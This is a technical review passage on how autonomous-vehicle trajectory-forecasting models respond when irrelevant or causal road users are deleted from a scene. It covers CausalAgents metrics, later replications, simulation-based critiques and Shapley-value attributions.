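Roelofs and colleagues report that deleting irrelevant road users changes the prediction error by 0.1 metres or less in most scenes, which is small compared with a lane about 3.5 metres wide. In a small minority of scenes the error changes by more than a metre, and the largest changes reach 8 metres. For MultiPath++, a change of one metre is nearly three times the model's average error.

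The published results do not include the exact share of scenes with these large changes, but the mean and standard deviation limit it. For MultiPath++, the absolute change in prediction error has a mean of 0.141 metres and a standard deviation of 0.21 metres. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds how much of any distribution can lie far above its mean, implies that the error changed by a metre or more in fewer than 6% of scenes. For example, the mean and standard deviation would be close to the published values if the error changed by 0.10 metres in 96% of scenes and by 1.15 metres in the other 4%.

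In that illustration, the four scenes with large changes contribute about a third of Abs(Δ). The rest comes from small shifts that may be unavoidable. In an attention network, the weights that the target assigns to other agents normally add up to one, so deleting some agents spreads their weight over those that remain, and the output will rarely stay exactly the same. Two models with the same Abs(Δ) could present very different risks, because one might shift every path by 14 centimetres while the other leaves most paths unchanged but occasionally misses a turn. The standard deviation gives some indication of which case applies. In all six variants it is larger than the mean, as one would expect when a few large changes account for much of the total.

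Abs(Δ) also reflects only changes in the distance from the true path to the closest predicted one, so a deletion could completely change the other five predicted paths without affecting it.

### Speed, crowding and distance

Roelofs and colleagues also grouped the scenes in three ways to see where the sensitivity was greatest: by the AV's speed, by the share of other agents they deleted, and by the distance from the AV to the nearest deleted agent.

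Abs(Δ) rose with speed in every model, though the results fluctuate above 45 miles per hour because there are few such scenes. Part of the trend may arise because faster cars travel farther, which makes the same relative error larger in metres. Suppose a deletion makes a model predict a speed that is 5% too low. Over an 8-second path, the prediction would be an average of 1.3 metres behind a car travelling at 15 miles per hour, but 4 metres behind one travelling at 45. The grouped results are in metres, so they cannot show whether the models rely more heavily on irrelevant agents at high speed or make the same relative errors over longer distances.

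In every model, sensitivity also grew with the share of agents deleted. This is consistent with the gap between RemoveNoncausal and RemoveNoncausalEqual, but it does not show how much of the change comes from losing particular agents and how much from having fewer agents in the scene.

Driving policies, the networks that steer a car instead of only forecasting, show a similar weakness. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) deleted surrounding vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes. With no other vehicles present, the policies drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier.

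The results for distance are less uniform, but sensitivity usually fell when the nearest deleted agent was farther away. This is expected if a model has learned that distant road users rarely matter. Labelling errors may also contribute, because an agent labelled irrelevant is more likely to have actually influenced the AV if it was close by, and deleting such an agent should change the prediction.

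Wayformer was the most stable model when all the deleted agents were far away. The SceneTransformers were more erratic and tended to react more strongly to distant deletions. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the SceneTransformers' single coordinate system is responsible, because distant agents' coordinates enter the network as large numbers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by changing only the coordinate system, and the models differ in many other ways.

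### Later measurements

Other researchers have since repeated the RemoveNoncausal test on newer networks, usually as a baseline for their own modified models. The results below are for the unmodified networks. MTR (Motion Transformer), EDA and HDGT are all attention-based forecasters. MTR dates from 2022, the same year as the benchmark.

| Source | Model | Training targets | minADE before and after (m) | Abs(Δ) (m) | Relative sensitivity |
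|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues | MTR | AV only | 0.339 → 0.360 | 0.073 | 21.5% |
| Ahmadi and colleagues | MTR | Usual targets and the AV | 0.384 → 0.407 | 0.075 | 19.5% |
| *CaDeT* | HDGT | AV only | 0.407 → 0.425 | 0.098 | 24% |
| *CaDeT* | HDGT | All agents | 0.567 → 0.582 | 0.125 | 22% |
| Jost and colleagues | MTR | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 12.7% ± 1.7 |
| Jost and colleagues | EDA | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 17.0% ± 0.4 |

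The HDGT results come from *CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, 2024), which reports robustness as 100% minus relative sensitivity. Its MTR results are almost identical to those of Ahmadi and colleagues. The two papers share an author and probably the same trained models, so they should not count as independent measurements.

Every result in this table is below the 2022 range, though HDGT comes close to it. The rise in average error has changed little. Where the sources give minADE before and after the deletions, it rose by 3% to 6%, within the range Roelofs and colleagues found.

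MTR scored 21.5% in one study and 12.7% in another, the lowest figure in the table. The network was the same, so most of that difference must come from how the researchers trained and tested it. The table therefore does not show steady progress from 38% down to 13%.

### Why the percentages cannot be compared directly

The choice of training targets strongly affects relative sensitivity, which fell by 12 percentage points when MultiPath++ was trained on all agents. Ahmadi and colleagues found a much smaller drop for MTR, from 21.5% to 19.5%, but they trained the model that scored 21.5% on the full training set and the other on only a fifth of it.

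Jost and colleagues also trained their models on a fifth of the data. In the 2022 study by Roelofs and colleagues, training MultiPath++-All on 20% of the training set instead of all of it raised its relative sensitivity from 25.1% to 37.2% and its Abs(Δ) from 0.226 to 0.386 metres. The smaller training set therefore does not explain the low figures for MTR and EDA, unless these networks respond to it very differently.

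A bigger difficulty is that Jost and colleagues give only percentages and do not say which agent was the target. The labels exist only for the AV, so the AV is the natural choice. But the errors they report elsewhere are for the dataset's usual targets, which are harder to predict, and MTR's average error on those is 0.673 metres. If the percentages are relative to that error, a relative sensitivity of 12.7% corresponds to an Abs(Δ) of 0.085 metres, slightly more than the 0.075 that Ahmadi and colleagues measured. If they are instead relative to an error close to the 0.384 metres in Ahmadi's test, Abs(Δ) was only about 0.049. The percentage therefore doesn't show whether this MTR was slightly more sensitive than the earlier one or much less sensitive.

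Deleting causal agents gave a relative sensitivity of 61.7% for MTR and 72.7% for EDA, compared with 26% to 42% for the 2022 models. In the later study, deleting causal agents had four to five times the effect of deleting non-causal ones, even though RemoveNoncausal deletes far more agents. In 2022 the two deletions had nearly equal effects. Either MTR and EDA are much more selective than the earlier networks or the two studies measured different things, and the published details are not enough to tell which.

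Chance differences between training runs are also large enough to matter. Jost and colleagues trained each model five times with different random starting points, and MTR's result varied with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The gap between 21.5% and 19.5% in Ahmadi's results is hardly larger. Small design changes can have a bigger effect. Ahmadi and colleagues built their own model on a stripped-down version of MTR, which they also tested before adding any component meant to reduce dependence on irrelevant road users. It was practically as accurate as the original MTR, at 0.385 metres against 0.384, but its relative sensitivity was 23.6% instead of 19.5%.

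In the most recent test to use the causal labels, Navarro and colleagues compared the average error on ordinary scenes with the average error on different, more crowded scenes from which they had deleted all the non-causal agents. The error was higher on the edited scenes by 22.7% for Wayformer, 24.3% for a reduced MTR, 30.2% for AutoBot (a small attention-based model) and 35.1% for SceneTransformer. These percentages resemble the 25–38% reported in 2022, but they are net increases in error, whereas the 2022 figures count increases and decreases alike.

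The corresponding rises in 2022 were only 3.3% for Wayformer and 6.0% for SceneTransformer. Chance differences between the two sets of scenes do not explain the gap, because the errors differed by less than 1.3% when Navarro and colleagues divided the data at random and deleted nothing. But their crowded test scenes had both larger deletions and driving that was harder to predict. They also had only about 31,000 training scenes, compared with 487,000 in the full dataset. Their results show that crowded scenes and large deletions together can substantially raise prediction error in models with little training data.

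## How much the whole set of predicted paths changes

Suppose an AV drives straight through a junction, and a model predicts six possible paths for it: four straight on and two to the right. If we delete some irrelevant agents, the best of the straight paths remains, but the other five now turn left. The minADE is unchanged, so this scene adds nothing to Abs(Δ). But a planner using the new set has to allow for a left turn that was not in the old one.

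Scoring all six paths against the recording would not solve the problem. The review *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) explains that a score would ideally compare the whole predicted distribution with the true one, but a recording supplies only one sample of what could have happened. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *TrajRS*, where they calculated how far a pedestrian's recorded past positions could shift before a model's predictions might stray more than a set distance from the true path. They did this once for the best path alone and once for every path. The every-path standard is hard for models that deliberately predict a wide spread to meet, because many of their paths must lie far from the one the pedestrian took. For one pedestrian, two of the four models received no guarantee at a limit of 2 metres until Zhang and colleagues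 loosened it to 3 metres.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the six paths a model predicts when all agents are present to the six it predicts after a deletion, without using the recording. This makes RemoveCausal easier to interpret, because the comparison measures only how strongly the model responds to the deletion.

### Counting shared grid cells

Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which treats each set of paths as a drawing on squared paper. They first resample every path to 100 positions per second. At 15 metres per second, positions taken ten times a second would be 1.5 metres apart and would skip over squares, whereas the resampled ones are 15 centimetres apart. They then lay a grid of half-metre cells over the scene and mark every cell that contains part of any of the six paths. If $A$ is the set of cells marked before the deletion and $B$ the set marked after it,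 then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} .$$

An IoU of 1 means the two sets of paths cover the same cells, and an IoU of 0 means they share no cells.

In an invented example, four of six predicted paths go straight through a junction and two turn right. After a road user is deleted from the scene, all six go straight. To keep the count simple, this example treats paths on the same route as running through the same cells, one every half metre.

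| Stretch of road | Cells before | Cells after | Shared | In either set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to the junction, 20 m | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Straight on, 40 m | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Right turn, 20 m | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| **Total** | **160** | **120** | **120** | **160** |

The IoU is 120/160, or 0.75, even though the model has stopped predicting one manoeuvre entirely. A trivial shift can lower it much further. Suppose all six paths go straight before and after the deletion, but afterwards they run half a metre farther to the left beyond the approach. The two sets share only the 40 cells of the approach, out of 200 that they cover together, so the IoU is 0.2. Real predictions usually spread over several cells sideways, which reduces the effect. Still, an IoU is more useful for comparing one deletion with another than for judging how serious a change is.

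To keep the calculation simple, Roelofs and colleagues ignored the probabilities and speeds of the paths. If the probability of the right turn fell from 60% to 1%, the IoU would still be 1. Speed affects the IoU only because a slower path covers less ground in eight seconds, and even that may not change it. For example, if five of six straight paths stopped at the junction while the sixth continued as before, the sixth would still mark all the same cells. Roelofs and colleagues mention earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another, as a more complicated alternative, but they found IoU intuitive and good at finding interesting changes.

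Measured by IoU in each scene, RemoveNoncausalEqual changed the predicted sets least for the three networks trained only on the AV, and RemoveNoncausal and RemoveCausal changed them much more. Abs(Δ) gave the same ordering, so it does not come from scoring predictions against a single recorded path.

Ettinger and colleagues had already used a measure that includes probabilities to check how much the agents in WOMD interact. Their model predicted one agent's motion twice, the second time with another agent's actual future as an extra input. They calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero for identical probability distributions and increases the more they differ. It exceeded 10 for 73% of pairs in the scenes selected for interaction and for 48% in the standard scenes. The divergence between predictions made before and after a deletion would likewise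 reflect a right turn that had become unlikely or a path that had slowed down.

### The closest pair of paths

Roelofs and colleagues also measured the change as a distance, which they call trajectory-set minADE. Let $p^i$ be the $i$-th path before the deletion and $q^j$ the $j$-th path after it. With $d$ as the distance between two paths, their definition is

$$\text{TS-minADE} = \min_{i,j} \; d(p^i, q^j) .$$

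A smaller value should mean that the two sets are more alike. The published values have no unit, but the name implies metres. The last column here shows the RemoveCausal value divided by the RemoveNoncausal value.

| Model | RemoveNoncausal | RemoveCausal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.65 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.103 | 0.094 | 0.91 |
| Wayformer | 0.0140 | 0.0164 | 1.17 |
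| MultiPath++-All | 0.114 | 0.114 | 1.00 |
| SceneTransformer-All, joint | 0.156 | 0.195 | 1.25 |
| SceneTransformer-All, marginal | 0.140 | 0.141 | 1.01 |

As written, the formula takes the minimum over all 36 pairs of old and new paths, so a single unchanged path gives a score of zero whatever happens to the other five. Suppose a model first predicts three straight paths and three right turns, and after the deletion it predicts the same three straight paths and three similar ones. The trajectory-set minADE is zero, even though the model no longer predicts a right turn. A stricter version would find the nearest new path for each old one and average the six distances. If each lost right turn were 12 metres from the nearest new path, that average would be 6 metres.

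The problem is worse when both sets contain several almost identical straight paths, because at least one path from the first set will nearly always be close to one from the second. Many forecasting models learn by adjusting only the path closest to the recorded one. Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) point out in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* that distance-based scores reward a model for placing many paths close together around the most likely manoeuvre.

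The measure can greatly understate how far some paths move. Wayformer's value in the table is 0.0140, or 1.4 centimetres. If every path in each set had a counterpart that close in the other, deleting the agents could change the minADE by no more than 1.4 centimetres. Under RemoveNoncausal it changed by 10.1 centimetres on average, so some of Wayformer's paths must have moved several times as far as the table suggests.

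The SceneTransformer trained only on the AV shows the opposite pattern. It had the lowest Abs(Δ) of all six variants, 0.067 metres, but even its closest pair of paths was 0.103 apart on average. Both results are possible because a path can move from half a metre left of the true one to half a metre right of it without changing the error. Wayformer therefore looks less stable than SceneTransformer when measured by Abs(Δ), but more stable when measured by the distance between paths.

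### When stability means that a model ignores other agents

Wayformer has the lowest value for RemoveNoncausal, which is good, but it also has the lowest for RemoveCausal. Roelofs and colleagues take this as a sign that it is less sensitive to deletions in general. A model can be stable because it ignores other agents. Navarro and colleagues trained a baseline on only the AV's own past movement, so deleting other agents could not change its predictions, but it forecast badly. On a random split of their scenes, its minADE was about 3.7 metres, compared with 0.9 for Wayformer, though some of that gap must come from the baseline's lack of a map.

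The other models' predictions also did not change much more under RemoveCausal than under RemoveNoncausal. None of the ratios in the table is above 1.25, and for MultiPath++ the closest pair of paths was farther apart after the irrelevant agents were removed than after the causal ones were. RemoveNoncausal deletes many more agents, so the ratios understate how selective the models are, but Roelofs and colleagues do not report trajectory-set minADE for RemoveNoncausalEqual.

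Wayformer probably does use information about other agents, because its error changed under RemoveCausal by an average of 0.122 metres, or 31% of its original error, compared with 0.068 metres, or 27%, for SceneTransformer. Its trajectory-set values may well be low because at least one of its six paths usually stays almost where it was.

### What the largest changes look like

Roelofs and colleagues also examined individual scenes that they picked because RemoveNoncausal had an especially large effect in them. These examples therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often.

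Roelofs and colleagues describe a scene in which the AV turned right and SceneTransformer predicted the turn with a minADE of 0.282 metres. After the deletion, none of its six predicted paths turned right, and the error rose to 4.17 metres. In another of their examples, at a different place, the same network also stopped predicting the manoeuvre the AV actually made.

When the irrelevant agents were removed, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. If another predicted path still followed the road closely, the minADE would barely change, and the trajectory-set minADE could be close to zero. The IoU would fall, however, because the stray paths cover new cells.

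In a third kind of failure, deleting other road users makes the vehicle's most probable predicted path slow down for no reason. This happened with a version of MultiPath++ that Roelofs and colleagues had trained for a million steps, far beyond the 210,000 at which it began to overfit. IoU is poorly suited to detecting this kind of change, since any faster predicted path along the same lane would cover the cells that the slowed path no longer reaches.

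The deletion improved one of SceneTransformer's predictions. With every agent present, the network did not predict that the AV would drive forward, possibly because of a spurious correlation with a non-causal agent in front of it. After that agent and the others were deleted, one of the six predicted paths went forward, but another turned right far more widely than a human driver would. Neither Abs(Δ) nor the average minADE accounts for the implausible turn.

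### Miss rate, overlap and mean average precision

WOMD's other standard scores measure some of what minADE leaves out. For the miss rate, a path is close enough to the true one if its error is within a tolerance that grows with the vehicle's speed and with time, and that differs for errors along the road and across it. The overlap rate is how often the most probable path would put the predicted vehicle in the same space as another road user. Mean average precision (mAP) is higher when a model gives high probability to a path that ends close to the true one, and lower when it gives high probability to a path that does not. It is averaged over eight types of movement, from standing still to U-turns, so that rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones.

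The table gives the values that Roelofs and colleagues found before and after RemoveNoncausal.

| Model | Miss rate (%) | Overlap rate (%) | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 6.4 → 6.7 | 18.8 → 19.1 | 0.554 → 0.524 |
| SceneTransformer | 5.9 → 6.4 | 21.1 → 21.0 | 0.475 → 0.447 |
| Wayformer | 5.9 → 6.3 | 18.7 → 19.4 | 0.546 → 0.539 |
| MultiPath++-All | 14.2 → 15.7 | 16.7 → 17.8 | 0.268 → 0.243 |
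| SceneTransformer-All, joint | 28.3 → 28.0 | 19.1 → 20.2 | 0.227 → 0.223 |
| SceneTransformer-All, marginal | 9.8 → 11.1 | 19.8 → 20.6 | 0.395 → 0.367 |

The miss rate and the overlap rate each rose for five of the six variants, but never by more than 1.5 percentage points. The fall in mAP is more consistent. For MultiPath++, mAP fell by more than 5% although the miss rate barely rose. Part of that fall probably occurs because the model still predicts an acceptable path but now gives it a lower probability than a wrong one. But a few extra misses among the rare manoeuvres could have a similar effect.

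The overlap rate is harder to interpret, because Roelofs and colleagues do not specify whether deleted agents still count as obstacles. If they do, a model scores worse for predicting a path through a parked car that was deleted from its input. If they do not, there are fewer obstacles to hit, and a higher overlap rate means more predicted collisions with the agents that matter.

Navarro and colleagues found much larger shifts on their crowded scenes with all the non-causal agents deleted. Averaged over five models, the miss rate rose from 47% to 59% and the collision rate fell by 22%. The collision rate counts predicted paths that come within 0.25 metres of another agent's actual path. Most of the agents a path could collide with had been deleted, so the lower rate does not show that the predictions became safer. The collision rate fell by 12% even for the baseline that never received other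 agents as input. That baseline's miss rate also rose by 12%, so harder scenes account for some of the increase in misses.

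## Tests in simulation, where the true effect of each agent is known

Every measurement so far depends on the assumption that the AV would have driven the same way without the deleted agents. Rahimi and colleagues, at EPFL and Stanford University, argue that this assumption can be false and that the 2022 benchmark is therefore a "highly biased measure of robustness". They simulated crowds of pedestrians so that they could delete one person and see how the target's path changed. On these scenes, six forecasting models made small errors in estimating the effect of pedestrians who did not influence the target, and much larger errors for those who did.

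Rahimi and colleagues have softened their criticism since they first posted the work in 2023. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Learning Causally-Aware Representations of Multi-Agent Interactions*, they "cast doubt" on the kind of robustness that CausalAgents measures. In the abstract of the version presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025, they only "revisit" it. Both abstracts report that models already cope fairly well when irrelevant agents are removed, but struggle with influence that passes through a third agent.

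### An agent's effect as a distance

Let $y_\varnothing$ be the path the target takes when everyone is present, and $y_R$ the path it takes when a set of agents $R$ is absent. Rahimi and colleagues define the causal effect of those agents as

$$\mathcal{E}_R = \lVert y_\varnothing - y_R \rVert_2 ,$$

where the bars stand for the distance between the two paths at each time step, averaged over the steps. If a pedestrian swerves around someone and is 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 metres away from the line she would otherwise have walked, that person's effect on her is 0.4 metres. For a single agent $i$, the effect is written $\mathcal{E}_i$.

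This definition compares two real paths and does not involve a forecasting model, but a recording contains only $y_\varnothing$. Researchers can try to reconstruct the other path, but then they have to assume how the driver makes decisions. *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023) does this with a simulator, an assumed controller for the vehicle and the assumption that the driver is trying to maximise a reward, which depends on speed, time to collision and time spent in collisions. If the assumed controller brakes later than the actual driver would have, the calculated effect of the car in front will be wrong.

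### When the recorded path is the wrong answer

In the same notation, with hats for a model's predictions, the change in error that a deletion causes in one scene is

$$\Delta = \lVert \hat y_R - y_R \rVert_2 - \lVert \hat y_\varnothing - y_\varnothing \rVert_2 .$$

Roelofs and colleagues don't know $y_R$, so they use the recorded path $y_\varnothing$ in its place. This is harmless if the deleted agents had no effect. But if the AV would have driven half a metre from its recorded path without them, the test would assign an error of 0.5 metres to a model that predicted both paths perfectly, while a model that ignored other agents would show no change.

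Rahimi and colleagues give two reasons why this could happen. One is that the labellers left out indirect causal agents. In their example, a pedestrian walks around an elderly pedestrian and into the path of the target, which slows down. Without the elderly pedestrian, the other would have walked straight on and the target would have kept its speed. A labeller could easily miss her because she never interacts with the target.

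Roelofs and colleagues had already accepted this gap in their example of a queue, where only the car directly ahead of the AV needs a label. They leave the recorded movements of all the other agents unchanged when they delete one, so how much the gap distorts their test depends on timing. Suppose the car at the head of the queue brakes during the first second, which the model receives as input, and the car directly ahead of the AV brakes three seconds later. Deleting the head car removes evidence that the model could have used to predict that the AV would slow down. If the car directly ahead also starts to brake within the first second, that braking remains in the input and the model loses much less information.

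The other reason is that labellers judge agents one at a time, but RemoveNoncausal deletes them together. If two people stand side by side in the target's way and the target walks a metre around them, removing either one may change nothing, so $\mathcal{E}_1$ and $\mathcal{E}_2$ are both zero. Removing both lets the target walk straight on, and $\mathcal{E}_{\{1,2\}}$ may be most of a metre. In their simulation, Rahimi and colleagues found that the target often changed its path when they removed more than two individually non-causal agents.

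Rahimi and colleagues refer readers to their appendix for a detailed scenario, but the appendix published at CVPR contains none. In it, they write that they removed only one agent at a time. They call this a simplified setting and leave the effects of groups of agents to future research. The evidence for the second objection is therefore the simulated measurement, with no worked example from traffic.

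That measurement also depends on how they decided which agents were non-causal. They deleted one agent at a time and looked for a change, which misses the two people standing side by side. The CausalAgents labellers watched whole scenes, so they would probably have marked both as causal.

Human labels don't completely remove the problem. Cars parked along both sides of a narrow street can make a driver slow down even if no single car affects the driver by itself. A labeller considering each car in turn might mark none of them as causal, and RemoveNoncausal would then delete both rows and leave a much wider street.

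### The simulated crowds

The simulator is based on a method called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Each simulated pedestrian has a starting position, a speed and a goal. At every step, the program gives each pedestrian a velocity close to the one that leads to the goal, but adjusted to avoid collisions. The calculation assumes that the other pedestrians will do their share to avoid collisions too.

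Rahimi and colleagues simulated scenes of 8 to 18 pedestrians in an open area. Each pedestrian could react only to neighbours who were close by and within a 210-degree field of view, and to some who had recently been visible. The researchers also made certain pedestrians follow others, to produce more agents that influenced the target only indirectly or not at all. They generated 20,000 scenes for training and 2,000 for testing.

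They then deleted the target's neighbours one at a time, compared the target's paths and sorted the neighbours into three classes:

| Class | Effect on the target's path | Visible to the target | Average number per scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-causal | Below 0.02 | Either | 1.31 |
| Direct causal | Above 0.1 | At one or more time steps | 8.35 |
| Indirect causal | Above 0.1 | Never | 0.48 |

The thresholds are presumably in metres, though no unit is stated. About two neighbours per scene have an effect between 0.02 and 0.1, so they belong to no class.

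These proportions are almost the reverse of those in recorded traffic. Roughly 73% of the simulated neighbours affect the target by more than 0.1, and only 11% count as non-causal. In WOMD, labellers marked 13% of agents as causal. The simulated crowds therefore provide few training scenes where a handful of relevant agents are surrounded by dozens of irrelevant ones, which is the situation the deletion tests were designed for.

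*CausalCity* (2021), which introduced a driving simulator for research on causal reasoning, suggests that influences between vehicles are harder to find when fewer of the possible ones are real. In its experiments, methods for discovering which vehicles influence which others did better when a larger share of the possible connections was real. Rahimi and colleagues generated denser scenes, with 30 pedestrians of whom more than nine were non-causal on average, but they used them to test how well their own training method generalises.

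### Average causal error

Each model received eight time steps of every agent's movement and predicted the target's next twelve. Because the simulator contains no randomness, Rahimi and colleagues trained the models to return a single path. They scored it by average displacement error (ADE), which equals minADE when there is only one path.

To find out what a model had learned about a neighbour, they ran it with and without that neighbour and measured the distance between its two predictions. This is the model's estimate of the neighbour's effect, $\hat{\mathcal{E}}_i = \lVert \hat y_\varnothing - \hat y_i \rVert_2$. The average causal error (ACE) compares the estimate with the true effect over all $K$ neighbours:

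$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \lvert \hat{\mathcal{E}}_i - \mathcal{E}_i \rvert .$$

If a neighbour's true effect is 0.80 metres and deleting the neighbour moves the prediction by 0.30 metres, the model's causal error for that neighbour is 0.50 metres. Unlike Abs(Δ), causal error does not penalise a model for changing its prediction when the target's path really would change. But it compares only the sizes of the two changes, so a model that shifts its prediction 0.80 metres to the left when the target would have moved 0.80 metres to the right has a causal error of zero.

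The next table gives the results for the six models, numbered from most to least accurate. The last column shows the error for direct causal agents divided by the error for non-causal ones.

| Model | ADE | ACE, non-causal | ACE, direct causal | ACE, indirect causal | Direct ÷ non-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.031 | 0.723 | 0.724 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 | 13 |
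| 3 | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 | 20 |
| 5 | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 | 15 |
| 6 | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 | 20 |

The error is between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal agents, between 0.330 and 0.723 for direct causal agents, and between 0.354 and 0.724 for indirect causal agents. Rahimi and colleagues describe the errors for non-causal agents as ten times smaller in all the models. The difference is more than tenfold in five of the six models, but only about sevenfold in the third model.

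They conclude that models are already partly robust to the removal of irrelevant agents, and that their main weakness is underestimating the effects of causal agents, "particularly indirect ones". Researchers should therefore study more closely what happens when causal agents are removed.

### How much the tenfold gap proves

A model that ignored every neighbour would never change its prediction, so its estimate of every effect would be zero. Its causal error for a non-causal agent would equal that agent's true effect, which is below 0.02 by definition. This would beat all six models in the column used to support the claim of robustness. As on WOMD, a low score may mean only that a model's predictions depend little on any neighbour.

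The same threshold shows that the six models sometimes react to agents that don't matter. A model that underestimates an effect of 0.02 can be wrong by at most 0.02. Every model's average error for non-causal agents is larger than that, so each must move its prediction too far for at least some of them.

The errors for causal agents, by contrast, can be much larger. Suppose a non-causal agent has a true effect of 0.01 metres and the model estimates 0.04, while a causal agent has a true effect of 1 metre and the model estimates 0.6. The errors are 0.03 and 0.40 metres, so the causal agent's error is more than ten times larger, even though the model estimates 60% of its true effect and four times the true effect of the non-causal agent. Dividing each error by the average true effect in its class would give a fairer comparison, but Rahimi and colleagues do not report those averages.

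Average causal error also does not distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so the table alone cannot show that models underestimate the effects of agents. The evidence for this is a plot for one model, AutoBots, in which most estimates for individual agents are below the true effect.

Some underestimation may be unavoidable for a model that returns one path. The models are given the pedestrians' past movements but not their destinations. For example, a neighbour might make the target swerve by a metre, to the left in half of such scenes and to the right in the other half, depending on the target's destination. Without that destination, a model will tend to predict a path down the middle, and it will predict the same path when the neighbour is removed. Its estimate of the effect is then zero, even though it may have learned that the neighbour matters. A model that returns six paths,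 like those tested on WOMD, could predict both swerves.

The models' particular difficulty with indirect agents is less clear than the conclusion suggests. Every model has higher errors for indirect than for direct causal agents, but by 19% at most, and by only 0.1% and 4% in the two most accurate models. The test set averages 0.48 indirect agents per scene, so it contains fewer than a thousand of them.

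By the triangle inequality, a model's causal error for an agent cannot exceed the sum of its prediction errors in the complete scene and in the scene without that agent. The first model in the table has an average error of 0.237 in complete scenes and 0.723 for the effects of direct causal agents. Its error in scenes with a causal agent removed must therefore average roughly 0.49 or more, about twice its error in complete scenes. We would expect similar accuracy in both if the model handled a scene with one pedestrian fewer like any other scene. Removing even one agent may thus produce an input that some models handle badly, so part of the causal error may not come from a failure to learn which agents influence which others.

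The table does show that accuracy is a poor guide to causal understanding. The model with the most accurate predictions has the largest errors about causal agents, and the model with the smallest errors about them ranks only third in accuracy. Accuracy did not predict relative sensitivity on WOMD either.

### Comparing the simulation with recorded traffic

The two sets of results conflict less than the word "counterargument" implies, because the deletions differ greatly in size. Rahimi and colleagues find partial robustness to deleting one irrelevant agent, whereas RemoveNoncausal may delete 35 at once. Suppose that each deletion alone shifts a prediction by 3 centimetres, about the size of the errors in the simulation. The 35 shifts would add up to about 18 centimetres ($3 \times \sqrt{35}$) if their directions were unrelated, and to more than a metre if they all pointed the same way. A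 model could therefore pass the single-deletion test and still change its prediction considerably when many agents are deleted at once.

Roelofs and colleagues also partly answer the objection about joint deletion. Their equal-number control, RemoveNoncausalEqual, still changed the error by 0.051 metres on average. A few agents picked at random from a crowded scene will seldom include a whole row of parked cars, or both members of a pair that matters only jointly. Joint effects could well explain part of the increase from 0.051 metres to the 0.131 metres under RemoveNoncausal, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 0.051.

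The control also gives Rahimi and colleagues some support, because deleting the same number of causal agents had nearly three times the effect.

Inclusive labelling is a weaker defence against the objection about indirect agents, because all five labellers could leave out the same car at the head of a queue. Nobody has counted how many such agents are among those deleted from WOMD. In the simulated scenes, a labeller who marked every direct causal agent and no others would leave an average of 0.48 indirect and 1.31 non-causal agents unmarked per scene, so more than a quarter of the unmarked agents would be indirect. The share in real traffic is presumably much smaller, since so many of the irrelevant agents there are parked cars and people on sidewalks, but it is not zero.

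Missing labels do not explain every failure. When the irrelevant agents were removed from one scene, MultiPath++ predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. That prediction would be wrong even if the labelers had overlooked an agent's indirect influence on the vehicle. Because such scenes are hand-picked, they show that real faults exist, but not what fraction of Abs(Δ) those faults account for.

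### From pedestrians to vehicles

The simulated effects are exact, but only for pedestrians who follow ORCA's rules. Rahimi and colleagues also used ORCA to predict the paths of recorded pedestrians in ETH-UCY, a standard dataset of five walking scenes. ORCA's average error was 1.28 metres, compared with 0.51 for AutoBots. They add that the restricted field of view may produce unnatural paths. Vehicles differ even more from the simulated pedestrians because they keep to lanes, obey signals and queue, and a driver may respond to brake lights several cars ahead.

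Rahimi and colleagues name *CausalCity* as a more realistic simulator for future work. Researchers could also re-run recorded traffic in a simulator trained on real driving, but such simulators have trouble with the kind of change that a causal test requires. When Schofield and colleagues forced the AV to repeat its recorded path while TrafficBots V1.5 moved everyone else, the realism score fell by more than 0.05 in about a quarter of the 4,393 scenes. In one of them, the AV stopped at a yellow light, and the simulated car behind did not react and hit it.

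## Measuring what each surrounding agent contributes to a prediction

Deleting agents as a group shows only their combined effect on a prediction, and deleting them one at a time can miss effects that overlap. Shapley values deal with both problems by adding each agent to every possible combination of the others and averaging the changes. Two studies have applied them to forecasting models, and their results appear to conflict. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2022) found that leading models ignored other agents on the standard datasets. Jost et al. (2026) found that newer models do respond to other agents, but that many of those agents make the prediction worse.

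### How Shapley values work

Lloyd Shapley introduced the method in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff fairly among players who had earned it together. In forecasting, the players are the agents around the target, and the payoff is the model's prediction error. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ surrounding agents and $v(S)$ the error when the model receives only the agents in the subset $S$. The Shapley value of agent $i$ is

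$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in square brackets is the change in error from adding agent $i$ to the agents in $S$. The fraction weights these changes so that the sum is the average change over all orders of adding the agents. Because $v$ is an error, a negative sum means agent $i$ reduces the error on average.

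Suppose a target has two neighbours, a car directly ahead and a parked car. The model's error is 1.20 metres when it receives neither, 0.80 with only the car ahead, 1.10 with only the parked car and 0.90 with both.

| Order of adding | Change from the car ahead (m) | Change from the parked car (m) |
|---|---|---|
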